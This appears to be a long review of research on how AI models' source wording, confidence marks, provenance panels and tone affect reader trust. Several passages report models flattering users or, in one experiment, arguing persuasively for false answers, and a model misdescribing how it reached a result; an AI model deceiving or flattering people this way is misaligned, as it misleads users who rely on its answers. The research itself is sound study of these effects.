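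Much also depends on which source the speaker names. "Somebody told me" is about the weakest attribution possible. Mahr and Csibra point out that a specific second-hand source can be better than direct experience, since a doctor may know more about what is causing a patient's symptoms than the patient does. By the same reasoning, "the museum's website gives 5 pm" could make readers more confident in an answer, while "from memory" could make them less confident. That would be an improvement if the website is more reliable than the assistant's memory, but not if readers would trust any named page, reliable or not.

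Mahr and Csibra measured blame as well as belief. After learning that both brothers were wrong, participants blamed the one who had said "Somebody told me" 1.54 points less than one who had made a bare statement. People who blamed a speaker more also tended to have believed him more, even after the researchers controlled for how likely the statement had seemed. Their explanation is that a speaker who vouches for a claim has something to lose, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. An assistant doesn't have a reputation at stake as a brother does, but its maker does. Source wording could therefore spare a company some blame for wrong answers even if it didn't help users spot them.

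Models discount hearsay too, which matters when one assistant reads another's output. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new evidence and measured how far their probability estimates moved. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when the evidence began "Someone said that" than when it began "Here is something else you learned". The study had no standard for how far the estimates should move, so the smaller shift could be sensible caution or an error.

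### Whether anyone remembers the source

A reader who repeats a fact a week later can pass on its source only if they remember it. Tosun and colleagues tested people's memory for source after five minutes. Turkish and English speakers read 30 sentences, half in a first-hand form and half in a second-hand form, which in English included an adverb such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". They then took a surprise test on which sentences they had seen and in which form.

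The 21 English speakers identified the form correctly about equally often for first-hand (62%) and second-hand sentences (66%). The 26 Turkish speakers who knew no English got 65% of the first-hand forms right but only 42% of the second-hand ones. Guessing would give 50%, so they mistook second-hand sentences for first-hand ones more often than not. They were also worse at recognising the second-hand sentences themselves. *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect?*, a later study of memory, cites a similar finding by Aydın and Fitneva that Turkish adults recalled more sentences with *-di* than with *-miş*.

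Tosun and colleagues conclude that speakers of a language with compulsory source marks give second-hand information less weight and so remember it less well. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, criticise the comparison because the English speakers only had to remember whether a sentence contained an extra adverb, while the Turkish speakers had to remember which of two verb endings it had. Ünal and colleagues instead showed people visual evidence of an event's aftermath and later asked what they had seen. Many reported seeing events they had only inferred, and Turkish and English speakers made this error equally often. The results for children are a little more encouraging. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* found that Turkish three- and four-year-olds who used the direct form more accurately were also better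 at keeping track of how they had learned things, though accuracy with the form for inferences was not linked to this skill.

People do even worse when the source appears beside the text but they have no reason to attend to it. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT's, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia's. On a surprise test, participants had an estimated 79% chance of detecting whether a statement was old or new, but at most a 5% chance of remembering the exact website. When they had forgotten the website, they had an estimated 12% chance of remembering that its content was human-written, and essentially no chance of remembering that it was AI-written.

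Source wording should therefore help mainly while someone is reading and deciding whether to check a claim. People did remember the adverbs in the English sentences after five minutes about two times in three, a better rate than for the websites, but the tests differ too much to attribute the difference to the wording. If a reader is likely to reuse a claim later, a copy of the sentence with its source is safer than memory.

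### Institutions that report basis and confidence separately

Some professions that write for decision-makers state both the basis for a claim and how likely it is. The US intelligence community's analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements. The directive also defines terms for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may add a confidence level, which reflects how well supported a judgement is, but they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

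The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has used a similar system since its 2010 guidance to authors. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a confidence level from very low to very high. Where the evidence allows, they also give a likelihood, with "likely" meaning at least 66%. "Likely" therefore has different meanings in the two systems, which suggests that an assistant's marks would also need a key that defines them.

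Basis and likelihood should be kept apart because the same probability can be more or less stable. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an event at 70% based on a single informant, and another reaches 70% from decades of records. One new report might change the first estimate a lot and the second very little. Similarly, the reader who has heard that the museum's hours changed last week can't tell how much less to trust the assistant's answer without knowing its source.

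The closest precedent for "from memory" comes from research funding. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asks authors to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. That support might be a careful examination of studies, a quick skim of them, expert opinion, or a vague impression from past reading. An author who admits to a vague impression tells readers roughly what an assistant would by saying "from memory", and readers know not to search the footnotes for more support.

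One objection to source wording is that thirty claims would need thirty marks. These practices weaken that objection because they ask for the basis of major judgements only. But none of them replaces a statement of confidence with a statement of source. They also rely on writers who know what they read and on readers who have time for a long document. Experienced people adopted these conventions because they seemed sensible, which isn't evidence that readers make better decisions with them.

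### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people the same assistant answer worded once as "from memory" and once as "from a page I just read". The nearest is *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a user study that showed people pairs of answers to the same query, one objectively better than the other. Of the features studied, source attribution raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored it. Participants' trust didn't always follow the quality of the answers, and some dismissed or overlooked the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic. The study had no condition in which the assistant admitted to answering from memory.

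Records of real conversations can't easily fill the gap. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they show what users say next but little about what users believe or decide afterwards.

A direct test would use each wording with both right and wrong answers, so that researchers could measure how well readers tell them apart as well as how much readers trust them. It would hold the assistant's stated confidence constant, since readers may otherwise take "from memory" as a hedge. It would also need a version of "from a page I just read" without a link, because a link makes checking easier regardless of the wording.

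## The case for showing the source on the screen

An assistant can also keep its wording the same and mark the source visually. In "The museum opened in 1887 and closes at 5 pm on Sundays", the year might have a grey underline that means "memory", and the closing time might have a small label naming the museum's website. Supporters of this view can agree that readers need to know where a claim comes from, but they want to keep that information out of the prose, where everyone has to read it.

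### What a screen can do that a phrase can't

A mark on the screen can apply to a single date, and a hurried reader can skip thirty underlines more easily than thirty phrases naming sources. For a reader who wants the source, a panel can show the line that gives the museum's Sunday hours, not just "the museum's website". For the price-to-earnings ratio from earlier, which no single source mark describes, the panel can list the web page for the share price, the remembered earnings figure and the division. None of this helps the cook with wet hands, because a voice assistant has no screen.

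Software other than the language model can also make the marks. Source wording usually relies on the model's account of where it got a claim, and that account can be wrong, as Claude's was when it said it had done a sum by carrying the one. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) presents BLIP, an add-on that picks out the text supporting a model's answer. Eight people compared its passages with those from an ordinary retrieval system. They thought BLIP showed the right amount of text 82% of the time, far more often than the ordinary system did, but they found long passages hard to interpret.

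Separate software can establish that a page agrees with the year 1887, but usually not that the model took the year from that page. Many readers won't mind, since they mainly want to know whether the claim is correct. But it matters to a reader who has already seen the page and wants a second opinion.

Designers have several options, and the museum answer shows how they differ.

| Design | What the reader sees | Main weakness |
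|---|---|---|
| Label | "Museum website, today" after the closing time | The reader has to open the page to see whether it agrees |
| Highlight | The year in red and the closing time in green | The reader has to know what the colours mean |
| Side panel | The website's line about Sunday hours, next to the answer | It takes up space and time |
| Overall score | "2 of 2 claims verified" | One number can hide a single bad claim |

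*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Double-check response" button already in Google's Gemini app, which highlights dubious statements in red and accurate ones in green. Clicking a highlighted statement brings up sources.

### How Provenance Density works

Zhang and colleagues propose showing evidence in a side panel based on a score called Provenance Density, which runs from 0 to just under 1. Software computes the score in five steps.

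1. A language model splits the text into single factual claims.
2. The software searches the web for each claim and keeps the top three results.
3. Each result gets a weight, which is the site's reputation multiplied by the cube of the match. Reputation is 1 for government and university sites, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit and Quora, and 0.5 for everything else. The match is the share of the claim's keywords that appear in the search result.
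4. The software adds up the weights for each claim to get that claim's evidence, *E*. It then raises each *E* to the power 1.2 and adds the results together to get *S*.
5. The model answers the original question five times, and another program looks for contradictions between the answers. *P* is the share of the ten possible pairs that contradict each other.

The score is then

*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh(*S* ÷ 5)

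where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off towards 1. Cubing the match means that a page with half the keywords counts for only an eighth as much as a page with all of them. The power of 1.2 favours a claim with several pages behind it over several claims with one page each.

Suppose the text includes the claim "The Harbour Museum opened in 1887", and the search finds Wikipedia, the museum's own website and a travel site, each with all the keywords. The claim's evidence is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the five answers agree, the score is 0.43. A second claim with the same support raises it to 0.73, just above the 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues treat as high trust. If one of the five answers contradicts the other four, then four of the ten pairs conflict and the score falls from 0.73 to 0.44.

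The example also shows some odd features of the score. The formula never divides by the number of claims, so the score isn't really a density, despite its name. An invented third claim with no support would leave *S* unchanged, so it would lower the score only if the five answers disagreed about it. The software also takes only capitalised words as keywords, so a page that dates the Harbour Museum to 1902 would count as full support for the date 1887. Wikipedia counts for twice as much as the museum's own website, even on its opening hours.

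### What 81 readers did with the panel

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a panel helps readers. They recruited 81 people who were not experts on the topics. Each read three short texts, about the history of silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had no mark, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had the panel. For a true text, the panel showed a high score, a count of five out of five claims verified, and a list of sources such as *Nature Physics*. Some of the texts were fabricated in the same scholarly style and included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B".

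The table gives the average ratings, with the topics behind each one.

| | Fabricated text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | 1.66 |
| Panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | 4.15 |

Without a mark, readers rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true texts, though the difference could be chance. With the panel, they rated the true texts more than four points higher. That effect is very large, and the panel both raised belief in the true texts and lowered belief in the false ones, which a blanket warning can't do.

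The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the topics differed. Only one of the three groups saw the panel next to a fabrication, and that fabrication was always the one about matcha. The 5.78 for unmarked true texts comes entirely from quantum computing, which people may have found harder to believe than silk. Zhang and colleagues argue that "Made with AI" labels make people doubt accurate text. In this study, true texts got a higher average rating with the banner than without it, but the topics differed there too, so this is weak evidence either way.

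The other, more serious limitation is that the panel was always right. The researchers set it by hand to show full support for true texts and none for fabrications. The study shows that readers used the panel, which in effect gave them the correct answers, so Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

The panel's usefulness depends heavily on its accuracy. As a rough calculation, suppose readers judge texts only by the panel, giving 8.08 to any text it approves and 3.93 to any other. If the panel is right about 75% of true texts and 75% of false ones, the average difference in ratings between true and false texts falls from 4.15 points to about 2.1. At 50%, the difference disappears, and readers are very confident in half of the fabrications.

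### How well the score finds false answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the real score on 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, 150 to questions that invited common misconceptions and 50 to questions about recent events. Another model labeled 41 of the answers false.

The usual measure for such a test is the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

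| | All 200 answers | Recent events only |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the web alone | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between the five answers alone | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Full score | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The web evidence, which the panel shows to readers, was useless for finding false answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that many pages support popular misconceptions and answers that were true until recently. The crude keyword match probably contributes too. Agreement between the answers did better, but it measures the model's consistency and gives the reader no information about sources. Its score of 0.92 on recent events is also unreliable, because only three of those 50 answers were false.

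The study of readers tested a perfect signal, while the working version performs close to chance. Together, the results suggest that people would trust a panel like this one, and that nobody should give them one until the software behind it improves a lot. Current models seem well able to check more strictly whether each page supports the claim, which might work much better than counting capitalised words.

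The check would still be slow. It took 17 to 26 seconds per answer on average, too long for ordinary chat, though software could run it in the background. The score also favours old facts over new ones, averaging 0.79 for the misconception questions and 0.64 for recent events. If the museum changed its hours yesterday, the correct closing time would have little support, and readers might take "unverified" to mean "untrue". People can also inflate the score deliberately, which a later section covers.

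### Labels, percentages and source icons

The experiment in which Warren and colleagues found only small effects was much larger and tested simpler marks. Each of the 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. It was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. There were six conditions:

- no mark
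- a line of text saying that confidence was high or low
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources plus wording such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, among other things, from 1 to 5 before learning whether the answer was right. The type of mark explained only about 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in the ratings. For perceived accuracy, no two conditions differed reliably after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Plain confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, the format that most interviewees preferred. These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Correctness alone then explained nearly half of the variation in trust.

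Marks may still help. The researchers assigned high or low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so a wrong drug dose was as likely as a correct one to be marked "high confidence". That is a sensible way to measure how people react to a mark, but marks assigned this way couldn't have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

The results allow a guess at what accurate marks would have done. Participants rated right answers about 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, and answers marked high confidence about 0.15 points more accurate than those marked low confidence. The two effects showed no sign of interacting, so it seems fair to add them. If every right answer had been marked high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the difference between right and wrong would have been about 0.3 points. That would double people's discernment, but only to about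 8% of the scale, compared with 42% for Zhang and colleagues' panel. Readers may give more weight to a panel that reports an outside check than to a chatbot's label of its own confidence.

Some interviewees took "confidence" to mean probability, others agreement with the sources, and others proof of checking, which suggests another reason for the weak effects. If three people read "85%" in three ways, its average effect may well be small even when each takes it seriously. Source marks can also be misread. One interviewee said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research", which may not be true if the link was added after the answer was written.

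Interviewees also tended to prefer sources that expand within the answer over ones that pop up on top of it, and they liked to see the exact excerpt behind a claim. The experiment couldn't test whether either feature helps because it used screenshots, in which sources can't be opened.

Participants' trust fell when they learned that an answer was wrong, and overall it fell further among those who had seen a high-confidence mark. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers lean towards caution. That protects the chatbot's reputation, but too much caution would bring back the blanket mark, which leads readers to miss right answers.

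### Red and green numbers

Colour-coding had a much bigger effect in another experiment. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Participants could question an AI search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One group saw plain text. A second saw each measurement in green if the model gave it a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. A third saw only the red highlights.

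The first two comparisons were easy, and all three groups did well. In the third, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong figure. Of the people with plain text, 26% chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw red only. Most of the benefit seems to have come from warning people about doubtful numbers rather than reassuring them about good ones.

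The highlights worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Many participants began by asking the tool for the whole comparison. In the groups with highlights, 5 of the 24 who did this in the second task followed up with another useful question, as did 15 of 31 in the third task, where the tool tended to be wrong. Without highlights, only 2 of 19 followed up in either task. The highlights therefore led people to check more often, mainly when they had reason to, which is what such marks should do.

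Several differences could explain why colours helped here when Warren and colleagues' marks did so little.

| | Spatharioti and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did the mark track errors? | Mostly | No |
| What did it cover? | Single numbers | The whole answer |
| What could people do about it? | Ask again | Nothing |
| What did the researchers measure? | Choice of car | Ratings of the chatbot |

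The first and third rows probably matter most. A mark that tracks errors gives people a reason to check, and a search box lets them do so. The fourth row also matters because ratings can fail to reflect a change in behaviour. Participants with highlights made far better choices than those without, but both groups rated the tool about equally reliable.

The experiment made checking unusually effective. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one in the third task, so a follow-up question was likely to get the right figure. In ordinary use, the same assistant may repeat its mistake when asked again. Even with highlights, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

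This result is also limited as a defence of source marks, because the red and green showed how confident the model was, not where a number came from. Participants who saw the colours were more likely than the others to complain that the tool gave no sources. The result supports putting marks on the screen, but it would fit the one-voice view equally well, with a colour expressing the hedge instead of the sentence.

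### Panels that show pages and calculations

Panels that show what an assistant retrieved come closer to real provenance. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mapped a fictitious company's emails, files and calendar entries and highlighted the items that the chatbot had retrieved. In one task, participants asked the chatbot who a certain employee was. Several employees had that name, and the chatbot merged them into one person. Ten of the 14 participants noticed the error by looking at the files.

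A confidence mark could easily miss this kind of confusion, because the chatbot made the same mistake consistently. A citation might not have helped either, since every file mentioned someone of that name. Participants could also see what the chatbot had failed to retrieve, which no mark on a sentence can show. But the study was small and had no figure for how many people would have caught the error without the map. Everyone used the plain chatbot first, so practice may also have helped. Participants tended not to check when a question felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple.

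Law and colleagues made a panel for claims that come from calculation. Their example is a chatbot's statement that 31.3% of users abandon their sessions between filling an online shopping cart and checking out. When the reader hovers over the number, the panel shows that 67.3% of South African mobile users added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout, and that 31.3% is the difference. The reader can then see that the figure is a percentage of South African mobile users, which is unclear from the chatbot's statement alone.

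In one of their experiments, 90 people rated ten such statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Computer code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Panel with steps | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The panel again did very well, but it had the same unfair advantage of highlighting every error in red. The code is a more realistic test, since readers had to find the errors themselves. Seeing the code helped, even though about half of the people who saw it were beginners or had never programmed. But readers who saw the code gave the wrong statements an average rating of almost exactly zero, so many of them must have been unsure or mistaken.

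Highlights that don't flag errors can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models colour the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. People checked answers in 47 seconds instead of 62 and got better at recognising correct ones, but the colours also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. Matching colours make an answer look careful, even though the mistake may lie in the reasoning between the coloured phrases.

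A panel can also make people more doubtful without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, using two interfaces. One showed the source text behind an answer, much as commercial products do. The other, also called PaperTrail, split the answer into claims, matched each to evidence in the papers, and pointed out unsupported claims and omissions.

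With PaperTrail, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a 7-point scale, but people kept just as much of the drafts. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, a difference well within chance. People also found PaperTrail less usable, and one complained that it looked "cluttered" on a laptop. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. The study didn't measure whether the edits made the drafts more accurate, so people may have made better edits without changing more text. Still, extra detail about sources wasn't enough to make people edit more when they had little time to use it.

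### Choosing what to mark

Showing less is one solution, but people may not want that. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants compared several designs and preferred the one that coloured every phrase by how factual it was. The researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand, so this is evidence about taste more than usefulness. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

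*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the marks instead. Its system picks out the passages that most deserve attention, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount of a long answer, it helped them check more efficiently than plain confidence marks did, and they found the work less demanding. For the museum answer, such a system might skip the closing time from the official website and mark only the year, with a note suggesting that the reader check it on the museum's history page.

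Marks on single claims can't cover everything that makes readers doubt a text. Before building their system, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in AI-written articles. Some doubts were about how two statements fit together. One reader wondered how people could have observed something in 1054 if the text later said it was first detected in 1968. The dates suggest an article about the Crab Nebula, in which case both can be right, because people saw the star explode in 1054 and first detected the resulting pulsar in 1968. An accurate system would have marked both dates green without resolving the reader's confusion.

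## Do readers take fluent, confident prose as a sign of reliability?

Readers who don't know where a claim came from lack information, but a confident tone misleads them only if they take it as a sign that the claim is reliable. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many readers do treat a model's fluency as a sign of truth, especially when the answer appears in a search engine or email program they already trust. Her essay has no new data and combines two effects that psychologists study separately: text that is easy to read seems truer, and people who sound sure seem to know more.

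### Text that is easy to read

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied fluency, or how easily a text reads, by changing only its colour. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so the students seem to have mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth.

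The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, so a clear statement would be rated truer than a faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true effect may be even smaller. In two online studies, Aktepe and Heck found that people read high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them any truer (*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, 2025). After adding the earlier published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

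Repetition has a larger and better-documented effect. People process a statement more easily when they have seen it before, and they tend to rate it as truer, which psychologists call the truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies and found that ratings of a statement rose by about 0.4 standard deviations between the first and second encounter, and that repeated statements were rated about 0.5 standard deviations truer than new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

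The effect depends heavily on what happens when people first meet the statement.

| At the first encounter, people | Later effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| saw a sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| saw a sign that it was false | −0.18 |

General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, which suggests that the disclaimer accompanying every ChatGPT answer may do little. Cues attached to particular statements had a much larger effect. In an exploratory analysis, people believed repeated statements less than new ones, reversing the usual effect, when the first showing included a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" (−0.57) or a cue that the source was unreliable (−0.73). Simple labels did not reverse the effect.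 The estimates for phrases, source cues and labels rest on only 7, 16 and 5 measurements, respectively. The phrases and source cues also indicated that a statement was probably false, which "from memory" doesn't.

In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report that the truth effect, the tendency to find repeated statements more believable, is absent when people concentrate on accuracy, whether their exposure to advertising is low or high. Someone who asks an assistant for a closing time presumably cares more about accuracy than a volunteer rating trivia, so the effect may be weaker there. But the benefit of judging truth early seems to fade after about two days, and people do ask assistants the same thing twice. Ye and colleagues found no sign that rewording a repeated statement weakens the effect.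 An assistant that gives the same wrong founding date on Monday and Friday, in different words, could therefore seem more believable the second time without offering new evidence.

Trusting fluent statements is reasonable if true statements are usually easier to process. *Reversing the Truth Effect* describes three experiments in which people who had been taught that easy statements tended to be false later believed easy statements less. What they learned from statements made easy to read by colour contrast also carried over to statements made familiar by repetition. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing repeated claims more makes beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth. A language model weakens the link between fluency and truth because it can write an invented date as smoothly as a real one. Readers could learn to ignore the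 smoothness, but they would have to find out which answers were wrong.

Colour and repetition are also only indirect tests of how readers respond to well-written prose. Zhang and colleagues' readers rated fabricated scholarly texts about as highly as true ones when neither had a mark, but nobody read a clumsy version, so the smooth style may not explain the similar ratings.

### Speakers who sound sure

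Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of competence. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) described two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave more extreme estimates than their record justified. Participants tended to prefer that adviser, and thought them more knowledgeable.

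Confident speakers can lose their credibility advantage when they make a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses' testimony. An error hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been sure of the mistaken detail than when they had been unsure, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible.

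In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues compared people who said they were confident with people who showed it only in their manner. Both kinds of overconfidence made a good first impression. Once observers learned how the speakers had performed, they preferred cautious speakers to those who had said they were sure, but still preferred those who had only looked sure to the cautious ones, since a confident manner is easier to disown.

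Readers may take an assistant's fluent prose as a way of speaking rather than a claim to be right. If so, an assistant that states a wrong date flatly could lose less trust than one that says it is 95% sure, even though both misled the reader. This is a guess, but it fits Warren and colleagues' finding that trust fell further after an error when the answer had been marked as high-confidence. Length may also make an answer more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate.

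### Warm answers and a search button

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) changed a chatbot's tone while keeping its facts the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, click a button for a Google search or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

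The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about two thirds of them. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030), but the estimate for right answers was almost the same size and only just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). The safest interpretation is that warmth made people more willing to accept any answer, the opposite of the blanket mark's effect described in the first section.

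Even a general rise in acceptance can reduce discernment, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Under the study's estimates, those figures would rise to 88.6% and 67.3%, and discernment would fall from 30 points to about 21, because acceptance of right answers has less room to rise. In the experiment itself, warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right.

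Access to the web didn't solve the problem. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots looked elsewhere less often. People were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so its answers apparently gave them little idea of when to check. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened.

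Opening more ordinary web pages wasn't associated with better accuracy either. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who uses them. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict, which made searching less useful than it would be for finding a museum's opening hours.

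The difference in tone was also modest. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is already fairly warm. The study is good evidence that style can affect what people accept, but it varied warmth, not confidence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the assured tone that assistants use for facts from both memory and live sources.

### Assistants that are always wrong

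In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an assistant's errors over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

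The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, some of whom had an assistant that was right half the time. The last two rows come from an experiment with 420 students, about half of whom had conversations.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
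|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Feedback helped a lot, but 61% of unsure participants still followed an assistant they knew had been wrong every time. Guessing alone would have led about 40% to switch. In the first two experiments, the instructions told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this wasn't enough, as with the warnings in the truth-effect studies.

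Jones and colleagues also conclude that people's trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In a further experiment, 263 adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another person, with feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person. By the last question, 90% followed GPT-5 if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time.

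Prose clearly contributed to this. In the experiment with 420 students, some got only the message "The correct answer is" followed by an answer. On the last question, this message persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. But conversation, which gave students an explanation to check, also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Among students who got no feedback on the first four questions, those who had a conversation accepted 81% of the assistant's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones when it disagreed with them. Those who got only the message accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

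Arguing for the truth helped an assistant mainly when participants were already confident. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that its advantage over arguing for a falsehood was about 17 points when participants were 90% confident and about 1 point when they were 50% confident. People usually ask assistants about things they don't know, so the lower figure is probably closer to everyday use.

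Earlier studies of human advisers were more encouraging. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people guessed the years of historical events with help from advisers who gave a best guess and a range. Participants could adjust to an adviser's quality without learning the answers, perhaps because a very wide range is a sign that the adviser doesn't know. The assistants in the new experiments gave no ranges. In a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works well if the people being advised are usually right. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by ensuring that participants got half of the early questions wrong.

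The experiments are a harsh test because the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make false claims. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may argue for it less skilfully. Participants also weren't supposed to look anything up. The researchers didn't vary the assistant's tone, but they did analyse the transcripts. Flattery was the only tactic in an assistant's opening message that was associated with success, while appeals to authority over the whole conversation tended to be associated with failure. Flattery such as "Amazing question!" may therefore make an answer more persuasive, though only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show this.

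### Feeling knowledgeable and feeling sure

Looking things up can also change how much people think they know. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had searched the internet for explanations later rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated topics, apparently because they mistook information they could find for knowledge they already had.

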